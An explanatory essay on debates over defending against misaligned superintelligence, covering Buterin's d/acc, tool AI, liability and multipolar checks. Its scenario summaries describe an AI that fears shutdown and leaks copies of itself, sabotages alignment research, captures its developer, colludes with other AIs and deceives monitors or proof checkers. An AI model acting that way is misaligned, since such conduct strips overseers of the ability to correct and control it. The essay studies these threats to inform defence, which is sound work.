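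Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) gives some theoretical support to the idea that a hardened world could resist takeover. In its simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when both are spending little and the defender once both are spending a lot.

An example with invented numbers shows how giving both attackers and developers better tools for finding flaws can make software less safe at first and much safer later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the developer have the same chance of finding each one. The attacker can use only the flaws the developer has missed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can expect to have 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 usable ones. If each finds 50%, the number rises to 25. At 90% it falls to 9, and at 99% it is about 1.

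However, one flaw can be enough. When both sides find 99% of the flaws, there is still about a 63% chance that the attacker has found at least one that the developer missed. Both would have to find 99.9% to bring this down to about 10%. If the developer falls behind and finds only 90% while the attacker finds 99%, the attacker has about ten missed flaws to choose from. The example assumes that the two sides search independently, though. If they used the same tool, they would tend to find the same flaws. That would help the developer, which is a good reason to make the best tools available to everyone.

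Buterin's own evidence was weaker. He had an AI research tool carry out a survey, and used it to show a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, assuming top-quality security techniques. We can't tell from this trend how fast an ordinary hospital would get software of that quality.

Buterin also argued from the critics' own assumptions. AI 2027 imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin said that if these copies could not write code without dangerous flaws, people should doubt that superintelligence is nearly as powerful as the scenario claims. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks secure software is impossible. It is weaker against Kokotajlo, because the copies work for the misaligned AI, which could write perfectly secure code for itself without fixing everyone else's.

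Buterin expected two kinds of software flaws to survive. Some arise because it is hard to specify exactly what people want a program to do. Others remain in unimportant software, where companies would rather add features than make it perfectly secure. He thought neither kind mattered for questions such as whether an attacker can take control of the machines that keep people alive. He may be too optimistic about the first kind. Hospital doctors must be able to override a safe dose limit in an emergency, so an attacker who convincingly impersonates a doctor can override it too, without breaking any code.

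Hardware needs checking too. He suggested building on IRIS, a project to make chips easier to inspect, and designing factories so that people can verify critical parts as they are made. New chips and machines spread more slowly than software updates, so this part of the plan probably depends most on an early start.

Barak also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because cheap AI labor would ease two problems. Companies prefer to spend programmers' time on new features, and small institutions can't afford staff to install every update. Barak's example of a nearly flawless program is the typesetting software TeX, whose author, Donald Knuth, froze its features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since.

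Barak also suggested that defenders might secure many different systems partly by securing an AI layer that they all share. That would save much work in defending against criminals, but against a misaligned AI it could break Buterin's precondition that no attacker can disable all the defenses at once, because whoever controlled the shared layer could control everything behind it. Barak accepted MIRI's argument that a much more intelligent player may have moves its opponent does not know about, and added that such a player could predict its opponent's strategy. He hoped that well-intentioned people would have more computing power than the attackers, which is not the case in AI 2027.

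### "You plus" an analyzer

Buterin wanted everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them, so that a superhuman persuader would face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" rather than a person relying on willpower. One early version is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks links and rumors. Such tools could also protect people from scams, which would give companies a commercial reason to improve them. Buterin also welcomed the internet's ongoing split into smaller communities, because it makes it harder for a single voice to reach everyone.

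An analyzer doesn't have to be as clever as the persuader to be useful. Detecting that a link leads to a fake bank, for example, is much easier than inventing the scam. But in AI 2027, Agent-5 wins officials over mostly with excellent advice, and an analyzer could check every sentence of that advice and find nothing wrong. To help, it would have to warn officials that relying on the advice was giving Agent-5 too much power, and the officials would have to listen even though the advice kept working.

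Buterin admitted it would be very hard to get such tools to everyone in time, but he thought a smaller goal might be enough. If decisions made over a few years settle everything, the people who most need protection are politicians, civil servants and certain employees of AI companies. Many of those he had met were already comfortable consulting several AIs.

Kokotajlo agreed only up to this point. In the race ending, nobody ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so officials would have no trustworthy analyzers. DeepCent's AI might be clever enough, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders would be right not to trust a Chinese analyzer. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, commented that people's ability to recognize an aligned AI might matter more than their ability to build one.

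In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, objected to the general idea that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that some people develop after long conversations with chatbots, and why nobody had built one beforehand. The question is fair because the technology for a first attempt already existed. Defenders may fall behind because nobody pays for a defense until the harm has happened, and a more powerful AI would not necessarily change that.

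### Stolen computers and captured companies

Buterin's weapon-by-weapon reply leaves out how an AI could come to use these weapons. One way is to obtain computers that its developer does not control. In the 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI called Agent-4 fears that its developer, OpenBrain, will shut it down, so it secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. It later sends copies to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world, and finally publishes itself online for anyone to run.

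Better security could prevent the break-ins. To encourage it, Buterin proposed in January 2025 that the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over should be legally liable if the AI uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give the owners of data centers, laboratories and factories a reason to secure them. But it doesn't help if the owner wants the AI there. In the 2026 scenario, the United States offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that let inspectors search their data centers for Agent-4. More than a dozen governments refuse and start using Agent-4, because they fear American domination more than they fear the AI.

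An AI can capture the company that built it without any theft. In AI 2027, officials plan for an AI that escapes and allies with a foreign enemy, and they agree on an emergency system to shut down any data center where something suspicious happens. But Agent-4 has no reason to escape while its developer, OpenBrain, trusts it to design its successor. Agent-4 sabotages only the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and AI 2027 compares it to a corporation that gradually takes control of its regulator.

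Air filters and secure hospital networks would not interfere with any of this. The relevant defenses are inside the company, and Buterin supported some of them. In his essay he favored alignment research, rules that make AI companies more transparent, and slower progress toward superintelligence. He still wanted more of defense to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves", because an AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against people.

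Kokotajlo said this was perhaps the only one of Buterin's policy conclusions he disagreed with. He too would rather protect potential victims when possible. But societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't put everyone in body armor, and he thought superintelligence was similar. In his view, the world might survive if some weaker AIs were misaligned, but not if the most powerful ones were.

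Buterin and Kokotajlo both opposed building a single dominant AI and trusting it to be good. Kokotajlo also accepted Buterin's warning that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if a balance of power matters. Buterin wrote that defense is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. His reply therefore makes a stronger case that defenders could survive a version of AI 2027 in which independent people and trustworthy AIs still had much of the new technology. It does not show that they would survive the scenario as written.

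### The challenge to write the scenario

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write such a version himself and suggested an outline: a page on defenses that people could start building immediately, a page on the moment when events depart from AI 2027, and one to three pages on how the misaligned AIs then fail to take over. Buterin could also have the AIs fail to win the trust of business and political leaders in the first place. In this format, he would have to say who builds each defense and how they do it before the leading AIs absorb or deceive them.

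As of December 2026, no published scenario seems to have met this challenge. The nearest attempt from supporters of d/acc is *AI Pathways*, which the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, launched in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it, and Buterin and others contributed interviews or comments. Its d/acc scenario runs to 2035, as Kokotajlo had wanted, and includes details such as neighborhood power systems that can disconnect from a failing grid. Poorer regions remain more vulnerable in the scenario. But the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents it as an alternative to the race toward human-level AI, whereas Kokotajlo had asked what defenders would do after losing most of that race.

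At least one reader of the exchange wrote a version that branches off from AI 2027, in which robots kill people in their homes and workplaces and the deaths frighten governments into restricting AI. Kokotajlo found the story's events implausible from early 2028 on. He argued that a misaligned AI would gain nothing from such killings while it still needed people's trust, and would probably try to make the robots safe.

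In the 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, humanity survives mainly because an aligned American AI has more computing power behind it. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, so they negotiate, and humanity keeps Earth but loses three-quarters of space. Its author thought that with more time the misaligned AIs would have won by concentrating on whichever fields favored attackers. One badly defended field could be enough for a takeover, even if Buterin were right about all the others.

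*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten RAND exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts faced a pandemic from an AI-generated virus. The exercises revealed gaps in both capabilities and institutions. In the scenario, the virus escaped by accident while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons, so the exercises did not test how participants would deal with an AI that was deceiving them.

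The lack of a scenario doesn't prove Buterin wrong, because detailed scenarios take a lot of work. Kokotajlo's team spent most of a year on its own hopeful one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than it would otherwise have arrived. That scenario doesn't rely on defenders to hold off a misaligned superintelligence either.

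## Keeping AI as a tool that people steer

Hardening assumes that a hostile superintelligence may exist. Another reply to the critics is that nobody has to build an AI with its own goals. Holden Karnofsky argued for "tool AI" in 2012, using the example of Google Maps, which calculates a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. If far more powerful AI also acted only when people directed it and kept no goals between tasks, defenders would still face misuse but not a misaligned superintelligence.

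### Buterin's three stages

Buterin proposed a path of this kind in 2023 and restated it in January 2025. For now, developers would build AIs as tools rather than highly autonomous agents. Next, people would work with AI through increasingly close connections, such as virtual reality, sensors that read the electrical activity of muscles, and brain–computer interfaces. Eventually, superintelligence would be a tight combination of people and machines.

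The closer connections are meant to save time. Typing a request and reading the reply takes at least a few seconds. Buterin hoped that a brain–computer interface would cut this to milliseconds and make it easier to get facts, suggestions or help with a plan. Later, people might use biology to improve the brain directly, and they might eventually upload their minds to computers. He also counted uploading as a physical defense, because a person who exists as data can keep backups.

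His safety argument is that if a person gives feedback at every step, there is less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, and less chance that it does something terrible on its own. If a hospital wanted to cut costs, for example, a tool would propose one change at a time, and a manager would reject a proposal to close the emergency ward. An agent with the same instruction might close the ward before a manager could review the decision.

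Buterin did not expect keeping AI as a plain tool to be enough for long. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he conceded that a person giving orders to a superintelligent machine would understand less than the machine, and that under competition, civilizations whose humans "take a back seat" would outperform the others. He compared the machine's position to that of an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and thought most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. He proposes merging humans with AI so that the people in charge are not so easily outwitted.

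Buterin has kept to this view as agents have improved. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* describes his reply to a developer who claimed to have built an AI that earned its own living, improved itself and replicated without a human. Buterin objected that such systems increase the "feedback distance" between people and AIs, so an AI can pursue the wrong objective for longer before anyone corrects it. According to MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*, he prefers models whose work people can edit as they go over ones that hand over a finished product.

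### Four other proposals

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of separate AI services could automate nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing proteins, and limited time and resources. Some could act as agents within their tasks, but the collection could be superintelligent without any of them pursuing goals beyond those tasks. Drexler was mostly predicting that developers would have little need for a single general agent, and he did not rely on a law against building one.

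Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues separated thinking from acting more strictly in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would not act at all. One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty. Researchers could use it to do science, and companies could use it as a safeguard on an AI agent. Before each of the agent's actions, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the agent could proceed only if the estimate was low enough.

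Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to enforce the boundary. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a good AI research assistant can be general and intelligent without acting on its own. Aguirre would allow systems like these but stop developers from building ones that combine all three properties at human level or above. He proposes limits on the computing power used to train and run a system, and the strictest liability for systems that have all three properties.

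Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, saw no need for a prohibition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expected businesses to avoid AI they couldn't control, because it would make too many expensive mistakes. They also pointed out that people can keep control without approving every decision. Engineers already control other machines with audits, restricted permissions and automatic cutoffs.

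| Proposal | What it permits | What it excludes | What is supposed to hold the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's path | Tools, then people closely joined to AI | Self-sustaining AI that runs without regular human direction | Liability, and products that people prefer |
| Drexler's services | Very capable services, including agents with bounded tasks | Nothing by law; a single general agent is unnecessary | Ordinary engineering and economics |
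| Bengio's Scientist AI | Answers, predictions, and agents that it guards | Any action by the Scientist AI itself | The design of the system |
| Aguirre's limits | AI that lacks at least one of the three properties | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Computing limits and strict liability |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology | Most uses, including supervised agents | Little in advance | Business incentives, regulation and ordinary safety engineering |

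Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal requires the least of people, but it depends the most on AI developing gradually. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. AI 2027 describes such a discontinuity. The framework gives a reason to doubt that this scenario will happen, but little guidance on what to do if it does.

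None of the five would prevent misuse. A Scientist AI that understood viruses well enough to help design a gene therapy, for example, would also know a good deal about making a virus spread. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, argued that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world can be used for harm as well as good, whatever the AI's own aims are. He gave the example of Evo 2, a biological AI model whose developers left out of its training data all viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms. As a result, the model is very bad at generating human viruses, but anyone can download it, train it further on the missing viruses and probably undo the precaution. Restrictions that keep a model a tool have the same weakness. A short program can turn a downloadable question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly feeding the model's answers back to it and carrying out its suggestions.

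### Who would pay for an agent's damage

Buterin hoped that liability would push the market toward tools without a regulator having to define what counts as one. He distrusted definitions partly because of SB-1047, a proposed California law that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million, by Buterin's figure. A rule about who pays for damage doesn't go out of date in this way.

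Buterin would start by making users liable, since they decide what an AI does. A law firm liable for anything its AI did would have good reason to prefer one that drafts a letter and waits over one that sends letters by itself. He described the aim as building "mecha suits for the human mind" (giant robots that a person wears and controls) rather than new forms of self-sustaining life. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, and some are anonymous. Buterin answered that the average customer of an AI company is large enough to be sued, so developers would still have to offer products that don't get their customers sued.

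Buterin also thought it reasonable to hold developers and deployers (companies that offer an AI as a service) liable. Both have money and a lot of influence over how safe a model is. He compared developer liability to a tax on control. A company could build something it does not control, but if it kept control, it would have to use part of that control for public purposes. This fits his support for open-source software, but it could work against keeping AI as a tool, because a company could reduce its liability by releasing a powerful model and giving up control over what people turn it into.

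He proposes making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment. This would mainly encourage them to harden it against attack, but it would also give data center owners a reason to refuse customers who want to run unsupervised agents.

Liability deters a company less when the damage it might cause exceeds what it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion wants to release an agent that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. If making the agent safe would cost $500 million, the company saves money by taking the risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap for disasters that an insurer could pay for, but not for an AI takeover, because no court would be left to order payment.

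Buterin acknowledged that liability does not apply to militaries. He thought they were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expected governments to exempt them and the companies that work closely with them from any safety rule.

### Why agents may beat tools

The best-known objection to tool AI appears in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), where the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave two reasons why agents would outcompete tools. The economic reason is that an AI that only advises has to wait for someone to act on its advice. A program that recommends share trades will lose to one that makes them, because the price moves while a person reads the recommendation.

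Gwern's other reason is that agents can be more intelligent. A system that chooses which examples to study, which experiments to run and where to spend its computing power will learn more than one that passively receives data. So even a company that wants only good answers has a reason to train an agent. Progress in language models since 2016 supports this. Developers have made them much better at mathematics and programming by rewarding them for reaching correct results through many steps of their own choosing, and much of the improvement also shows up when the model only answers a question.

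Drexler's distinction somewhat weakens Gwern's argument. An AI can choose its own steps while it solves a problem and still stop when it has the answer. Gwern showed that freedom within a task is useful, but that does not mean an AI with lasting aims would earn its owner more than one without them. But the tasks keep getting longer. An AI assigned to run a company for a year has a bounded task, yet for most of that year it would be hard to distinguish from an agent with its own aims.

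### The person as the slow part

Suppose an AI needs one second for each step of a project and a person needs ten seconds to check the step, so each step takes 11 seconds. If a new model works a hundred times faster, each step takes 10.01 seconds, and the pair works only about 10% faster. A project of a thousand steps would then take them two hours and 47 minutes, while the new model could finish it alone in ten seconds.

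A brain–computer interface could cut communication time to milliseconds, but the person would still need time to think. If reading and typing take four of the person's ten seconds, a perfect interface saves those four, and the remaining six seconds of thinking still add up to an hour and 40 minutes over the project. To go much faster, the person would also have to think faster, which is why Buterin's path continues from interfaces to changing the brain and uploading the mind.

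The person could instead approve the whole plan once and let the AI carry it out. The project would then take about 20 seconds, twice as long as it would with no human involved. That delay is short enough for this kind of oversight to survive competition. But the AI would choose the thousand steps by itself, and Buterin wanted people to keep doing that planning. A person who approves plans too complicated to follow may also have little real influence over them.

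The tool path is therefore most practical where a few decisions matter much more than the rest. A laboratory could let an AI analyze data freely but require a person's signature before it orders DNA. That works if people can tell in advance which steps are dangerous. A superintelligence trying to deceive them would look for a dangerous series of steps that each seemed harmless.

### Whether merging could come in time

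Good brain-computer interfaces are still a long way off. In 2023 a Stanford team used a brain implant to let a woman who had lost her speech communicate at 62 words a minute. This was a record at the time, but people talk at about 160. Implants also need surgery and years of human trials, and a faster AI can't do much to shorten the trials.

AI has moved much faster. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) observed that it went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. One of the two schools of thought he described about what comes next holds that AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. If that school is right, the third stage of his plan will not be ready, and the second will have barely begun.

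Buterin seems to see the difficulty. In a16z crypto's podcast *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), he debated Guillaume Verdon, who founded the hardware company Extropic and is a leading advocate of e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. According to Coinlive, Buterin said that computing power alone cannot speed up the paths that take human involvement seriously. He thought it would be safer for human-level AI to arrive in eight years than in four. He would accept a delay of four years but not four hundred, and he doubted that humanity can actually choose the eight-year path. His happy ending thus depends on extra time that keeping AI as a tool does not itself provide.

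Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, suspected that merging with AI is a "vain hope". One reason for doubt is that the human half might add nothing. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a program could beat the program alone, but as the programs improved, the person's help stopped mattering. If the same happened in a merged mind, people would be under pressure to let the machine half decide, and the competition between tools and agents would continue inside that mind.

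Nielsen raised a different problem, that enhancing people may speed up the race. More capable people would invent things faster, including weapons that are hard to defend against. He thought enhancement changes the conditions of the alignment problem but could not tell whether for better or worse. Enhancement might be worth the risk if it improved people's judgment as quickly as their inventiveness, but there is no evidence yet that it would.

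Closer ties to machines might also give power to their makers. For this reason, Buterin wanted a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work on brain interfaces. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen replied that openness helps less than it seems. Anyone may modify an open-source web browser, but hardly anyone has the skill and time, so nearly everyone uses what the developers give them. A superintelligent assistant might make the changes on request, but he expected this to help only partly, since specifying what you want is also a rare skill.

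### Agents already in use

Companies began adopting AI agents before this argument was settled. In a McKinsey survey of almost 2,000 people in mid-2025, 23% said their organization was expanding its use of agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. Use was still limited, with no more than 10% reporting such expansion in any single business function.

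*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, examined how people used the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

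These programmers were still steering, but they had mostly stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent and intervened when needed. They gave up the closest kind of control because it was tedious and the agent usually did well without it, not because a foreign rival forced them to. This counts somewhat against Buterin's first stage, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's broader idea of control quite well. Both sets of figures predate most of 2026 and probably understate how far agents had spread by the end of that year.

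It is therefore too late to keep AI a tool by avoiding agents altogether. People could still prevent agents from running indefinitely, acquiring their own resources or designing their successors without review. To do that, courts or insurers would have to make unsupervised agents expensive before a disaster, and governments would have to apply the same limits to their armed forces. Rival developers would also need some assurance that the others were observing these limits. Buterin criticized a plan, defended by Scott Alexander, in which the more safety-minded companies race ahead to gain time to make their AI safe before the others catch up. A company that expects its rivals to build autonomous agents can use the same reasoning to justify building them first.

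Chess gives some hope that people can keep steering AI, as Nielsen pointed out in reply to Buterin's remark about civilizations that take a back seat. Programs have been far better than people for years, yet the world champion is still human. But the championship's organizers exclude machines, and its spectators want to watch people. Courts and parliaments could adopt a similar rule, since the public cares who makes a decision as well as what it is. Such a rule would be much harder to keep in a weapons programme or an AI laboratory, where the side with the better result wins and no organizer can disqualify anyone.

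## Many AI defenders that check one another

Another reply to the critics is that powerful AIs will act on their own, but people can try to keep any one of them from overpowering the rest. In a multipolar world, where several AIs have comparable power, if one tried to seize control, others could expose it or fight back. Buterin's claim that the second-strongest AI could protect people from the strongest depends on such a world.

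### An AI for every country, company and person

Buterin called this idea "polytheistic AI" in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Every country, and perhaps every company and individual, would have its own AI. Because so many different people would control them, nobody could use one to take over the world. He said that under any political theory based on human history, this would be better than building one all-powerful AI and hoping it turns out well.

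The public may agree. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 351* (2023) describes nine Twitter polls that Buterin ran. In each, most respondents would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years than let a single company, government or international body monopolize it. Clark, who cofounded Anthropic, called the polls extremely unscientific but probably informative.

Buterin also wanted many AIs for safety reasons. In his reply to AI 2027, he warned that if people built one dominant AI and it became misaligned, they would have nothing left to use against it. Even if it started out aligned, everyone's survival would depend on its staying that way, and he couldn't see how humanity would ever end that dependence. He therefore wanted advanced AI to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, though he did not think this justified speeding up the most advanced models just because they were open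 source.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that if a single AI is going to win, its developers have to align it perfectly on the first attempt. He thinks a world of many competing AIs is more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, computer hardware has physical limits and the leading developers are closely matched.

Competition might also push a hostile AI to act too early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects its developer to delete it may prefer a small chance of takeover to certain defeat. If new models replace old ones every few months, a misaligned AI may have to act while the defenders are still about as strong as it is.

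Buterin himself was not sure the balance would last. He told 80,000 Hours that one AI could easily get far ahead, for example by discovering nanotechnology and using it to make further discoveries before anyone else. He also saw advantages in central control, since fewer developers would be racing one another and people would have a better chance of switching off an AI that became dangerous.

### Copying a hostile AI's strategy

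People need AIs that can match whatever a hostile AI does. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated this requirement more precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that gains them about as much. The influence must be flexible, meaning the group can decide later how to use it.

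Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can copy what the AI does, none of the hundred players has an advantage, so each can expect to end up with 1% of the influence, and people as a whole can expect to keep 99%. Christiano credited this argument to another researcher, Jessica Taylor.

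Aligned AIs can most easily copy a misaligned AI's strategy when the strategy is to gather resources. If a misaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned one can trade in the same way and put the profits in its users' bank account. Other strategies work only for large groups. For example, a group can gain by preferring to work with people who share its values, but this helps a majority more than a minority.

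Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was that people might learn to build very capable AI without learning to align it. Building such an AI would help only those who shared its goals.

Several of the other problems would remain even if people had aligned AIs. People need a livable environment, so an AI that doesn't need one could threaten them with a plague. An attacker could also gain control of an aligned AI by persuading its users to want something else. And a group that controlled 1% of the world's resources could threaten to destroy everything unless it got half of them, a strategy the majority could not copy.

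People also care about many things besides long-term influence. If the AI had 1% of all resources and used all of them to gain influence, while people used only a tenth of theirs, the AI would account for 1 part in 10.9 of the resources used. It could then expect about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

Christiano concluded that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He added that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's harmful strategy, because it can stop the minority instead. Stopping the minority is much closer to what d/acc needs. If an AI released a plague, people would gain nothing by releasing one too. They would need filters and vaccines that worked, which they might not have even if they kept 99% of the world's resources.

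In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep their share. But he usually worried about people releasing AIs without having solved alignment, in which case he expected the misaligned AIs to end up with most of the resources.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, was pessimistic even about a world with some aligned AIs. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he considered a case where careful developers build an aligned AI and someone careless later builds a misaligned one. He argued that destroying things can be much easier than protecting them. He also expected the aligned AI to be at a disadvantage because it would obey laws and wait for people's permission. For example, if it found a hostile AI running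 in a foreign data center, it might not be allowed to break in.

This is a serious problem for any plan in which friendly AIs hunt down hostile ones. It is less of a problem for hardening, since an AI that helps install air filters or fix a hospital's software needs only the owner's consent. Governments could also agree in advance to give their AIs emergency powers, though they would have to trust the AIs enough to do so.

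### Whether anyone would have a loyal AI

Kokotajlo's objection that nobody in the race ending has a loyal AI also applies to this plan. He allowed that academics or small companies might work out in 2028 how to align an AI of roughly human ability, but he thought that would be too late and that OpenBrain's AI might be holding back their research with regulation and distractions.

More competitors would not necessarily help. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the most advanced AI. But at least one of them would still have to align its AI, and he expected the extra work to delay that company by more than three months. In such a close race, the most careful company would therefore fall behind its competitors.

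If Tom Davidson is right that defenders a few months behind the leading AI could still act in time, it may be enough for one company to solve alignment. Davidson saw this as a reason not to merge all the companies into one project, since that project might fail to solve it. How long a delay defenders could survive depends on how fast the leading AI improves.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler argues that people can get trustworthy results from several AIs that they don't trust individually, so they don't need a loyal one. Some AIs would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find problems with them. People would choose a plan, specialized agents would carry it out in small steps, and separate AIs would monitor the work. Drexler points out that human organizations already work much like this. A company can have reliable accounts even if some of its employees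 would steal, because auditors check the books. But this only works if the auditors notice the theft and aren't taking a share of the money.

### Similar training and similar faults

Abram Demski argued in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that even hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies might not provide the balance Buterin wanted, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. Demski added that some AIs already acted like others because text from one model had got into another's training data.

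Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten leading AIs and each has a 30% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misaligned is 0.3^10, or about six in a million, but the probability that at least one is misaligned is 97%. The ten would almost certainly include at least one aligned AI and one misaligned AI, and people's safety would depend on which could defeat the other.

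Suppose ten developers all use the same training method, and there is a 20% chance that a flaw in it makes all their AIs misaligned. The chance that none of them has an aligned AI is at least 20%. Adding another thousand AIs trained the same way would not reduce that chance.

This is a problem for d/acc, because spreading AI widely does not make it more varied. If every town protected itself with the same open-weight model, no company could switch off the towns' defenses, but an attacker who found one flaw in the model could use it against every town. To avoid this, the towns would need models from developers who used different data and methods, but few organizations can afford to train a leading model from scratch.

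Even training the AIs differently would not guarantee that they caught one another. Two models that each cheated on 4% of their tasks might cheat in completely different situations or in exactly the same ones. Checking is also a different job from doing the task, so a model that rarely cheats might still fail to notice or report another model's cheating. And an AI that behaves well in tests might behave differently if it had a realistic chance of gaining power.

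### When AIs would find it hard to collude

Even AIs with different faults might help each other. Drexler thinks critics have been too quick to assume they would, and he lists conditions that make such cooperation easier or harder. The last column of the table applies his conditions to a world in which rival countries and companies each have powerful AI agents.

| Condition | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Rival AI agents in the world |
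|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few AIs have to take part | Many have to take part | A few companies make the leading models |
| Defectors | The plan works without them | One defector can ruin it | This depends on the plan |
| Similarity | The AIs have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict | Their owners compete, but their training is similar |
| Communication | Any AI can contact any other | Information flows through a few limited channels | Many of them can use the internet |
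| Repetition | They make repeated decisions that others can see | They make one decision, which others can barely see | They deal with one another for months or years |
| Shared knowledge | They all know about these conditions | They lack important facts about their situation | They probably know a great deal |

Drexler was writing mainly about AIs that answer questions, where people control the information each one receives. He argues that developers have practical reasons to choose conditions that make collusion harder. Several different AIs will produce better proposals than one, and varied critics will find more mistakes. A model that starts afresh with each question gives more stable answers and has no chance to build a relationship with other AIs.

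A hospital could use this approach to improve its network. An AI from one company would propose a change, and an AI from another would look for hidden ways in. The two could communicate only through the written proposal. To collude on a back door, the first AI would have to include it without any prior agreement and rely on the second to notice it and keep quiet.

The agents in Buterin's polytheistic world would meet far fewer of Drexler's conditions, because they would work for years, talk to one another and know a lot about the world. Drexler's argument therefore supports using untrusted AIs to design defenses under careful supervision more than relying on a balance of power among independent agents.

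Critics respond that if twenty AIs are much smarter than people and would all gain by cooperating, people shouldn't expect to outwit them. The AIs might not even have to communicate, since each could predict how the others would behave and cooperate if it expected them to do the same. But such predictions require detailed knowledge of the other AIs, which people could try to withhold. The AIs would also need some way to tell whether they could trust one another, and a reliable way to inspect another AI's goals would be just as useful to human overseers.

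The number of AIs matters here too, but only if they decide separately. Suppose twenty AIs would all have to keep a plot secret, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that none does is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the twenty are copies of one model in the same situation, they will probably all make the same choice, and the chance of secrecy could be as high as 95%. Agreement among many copies is therefore little more evidence than one AI's opinion.

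### Making a deal with one of the AIs

Lukas Finnveden thought that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Commenting under Kokotajlo's post, Davidson asked why they would all side with one another instead of with people. If just one sided with people, it could report the rest, and people could openly offer a reward for reporting.

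A commenter called GideonF gave the example of three misaligned AIs that would each get a third of the universe's reachable resources if they took over together. People could offer one of them 80% to help defeat the other two. That AI would more than double its share, and humanity would keep 20% instead of nothing.

Thane Ruthenis replied that humanity could not enforce a deal like this, and that the AI would betray people as soon as it no longer needed them. If people asked it for tools to check that it was keeping its promise, it would sabotage the tools. Even if the tools came with mathematical proofs that they worked, Ruthenis expected a superintelligence to exploit errors in the software that checked the proofs, or in people's understanding of what the tools did.

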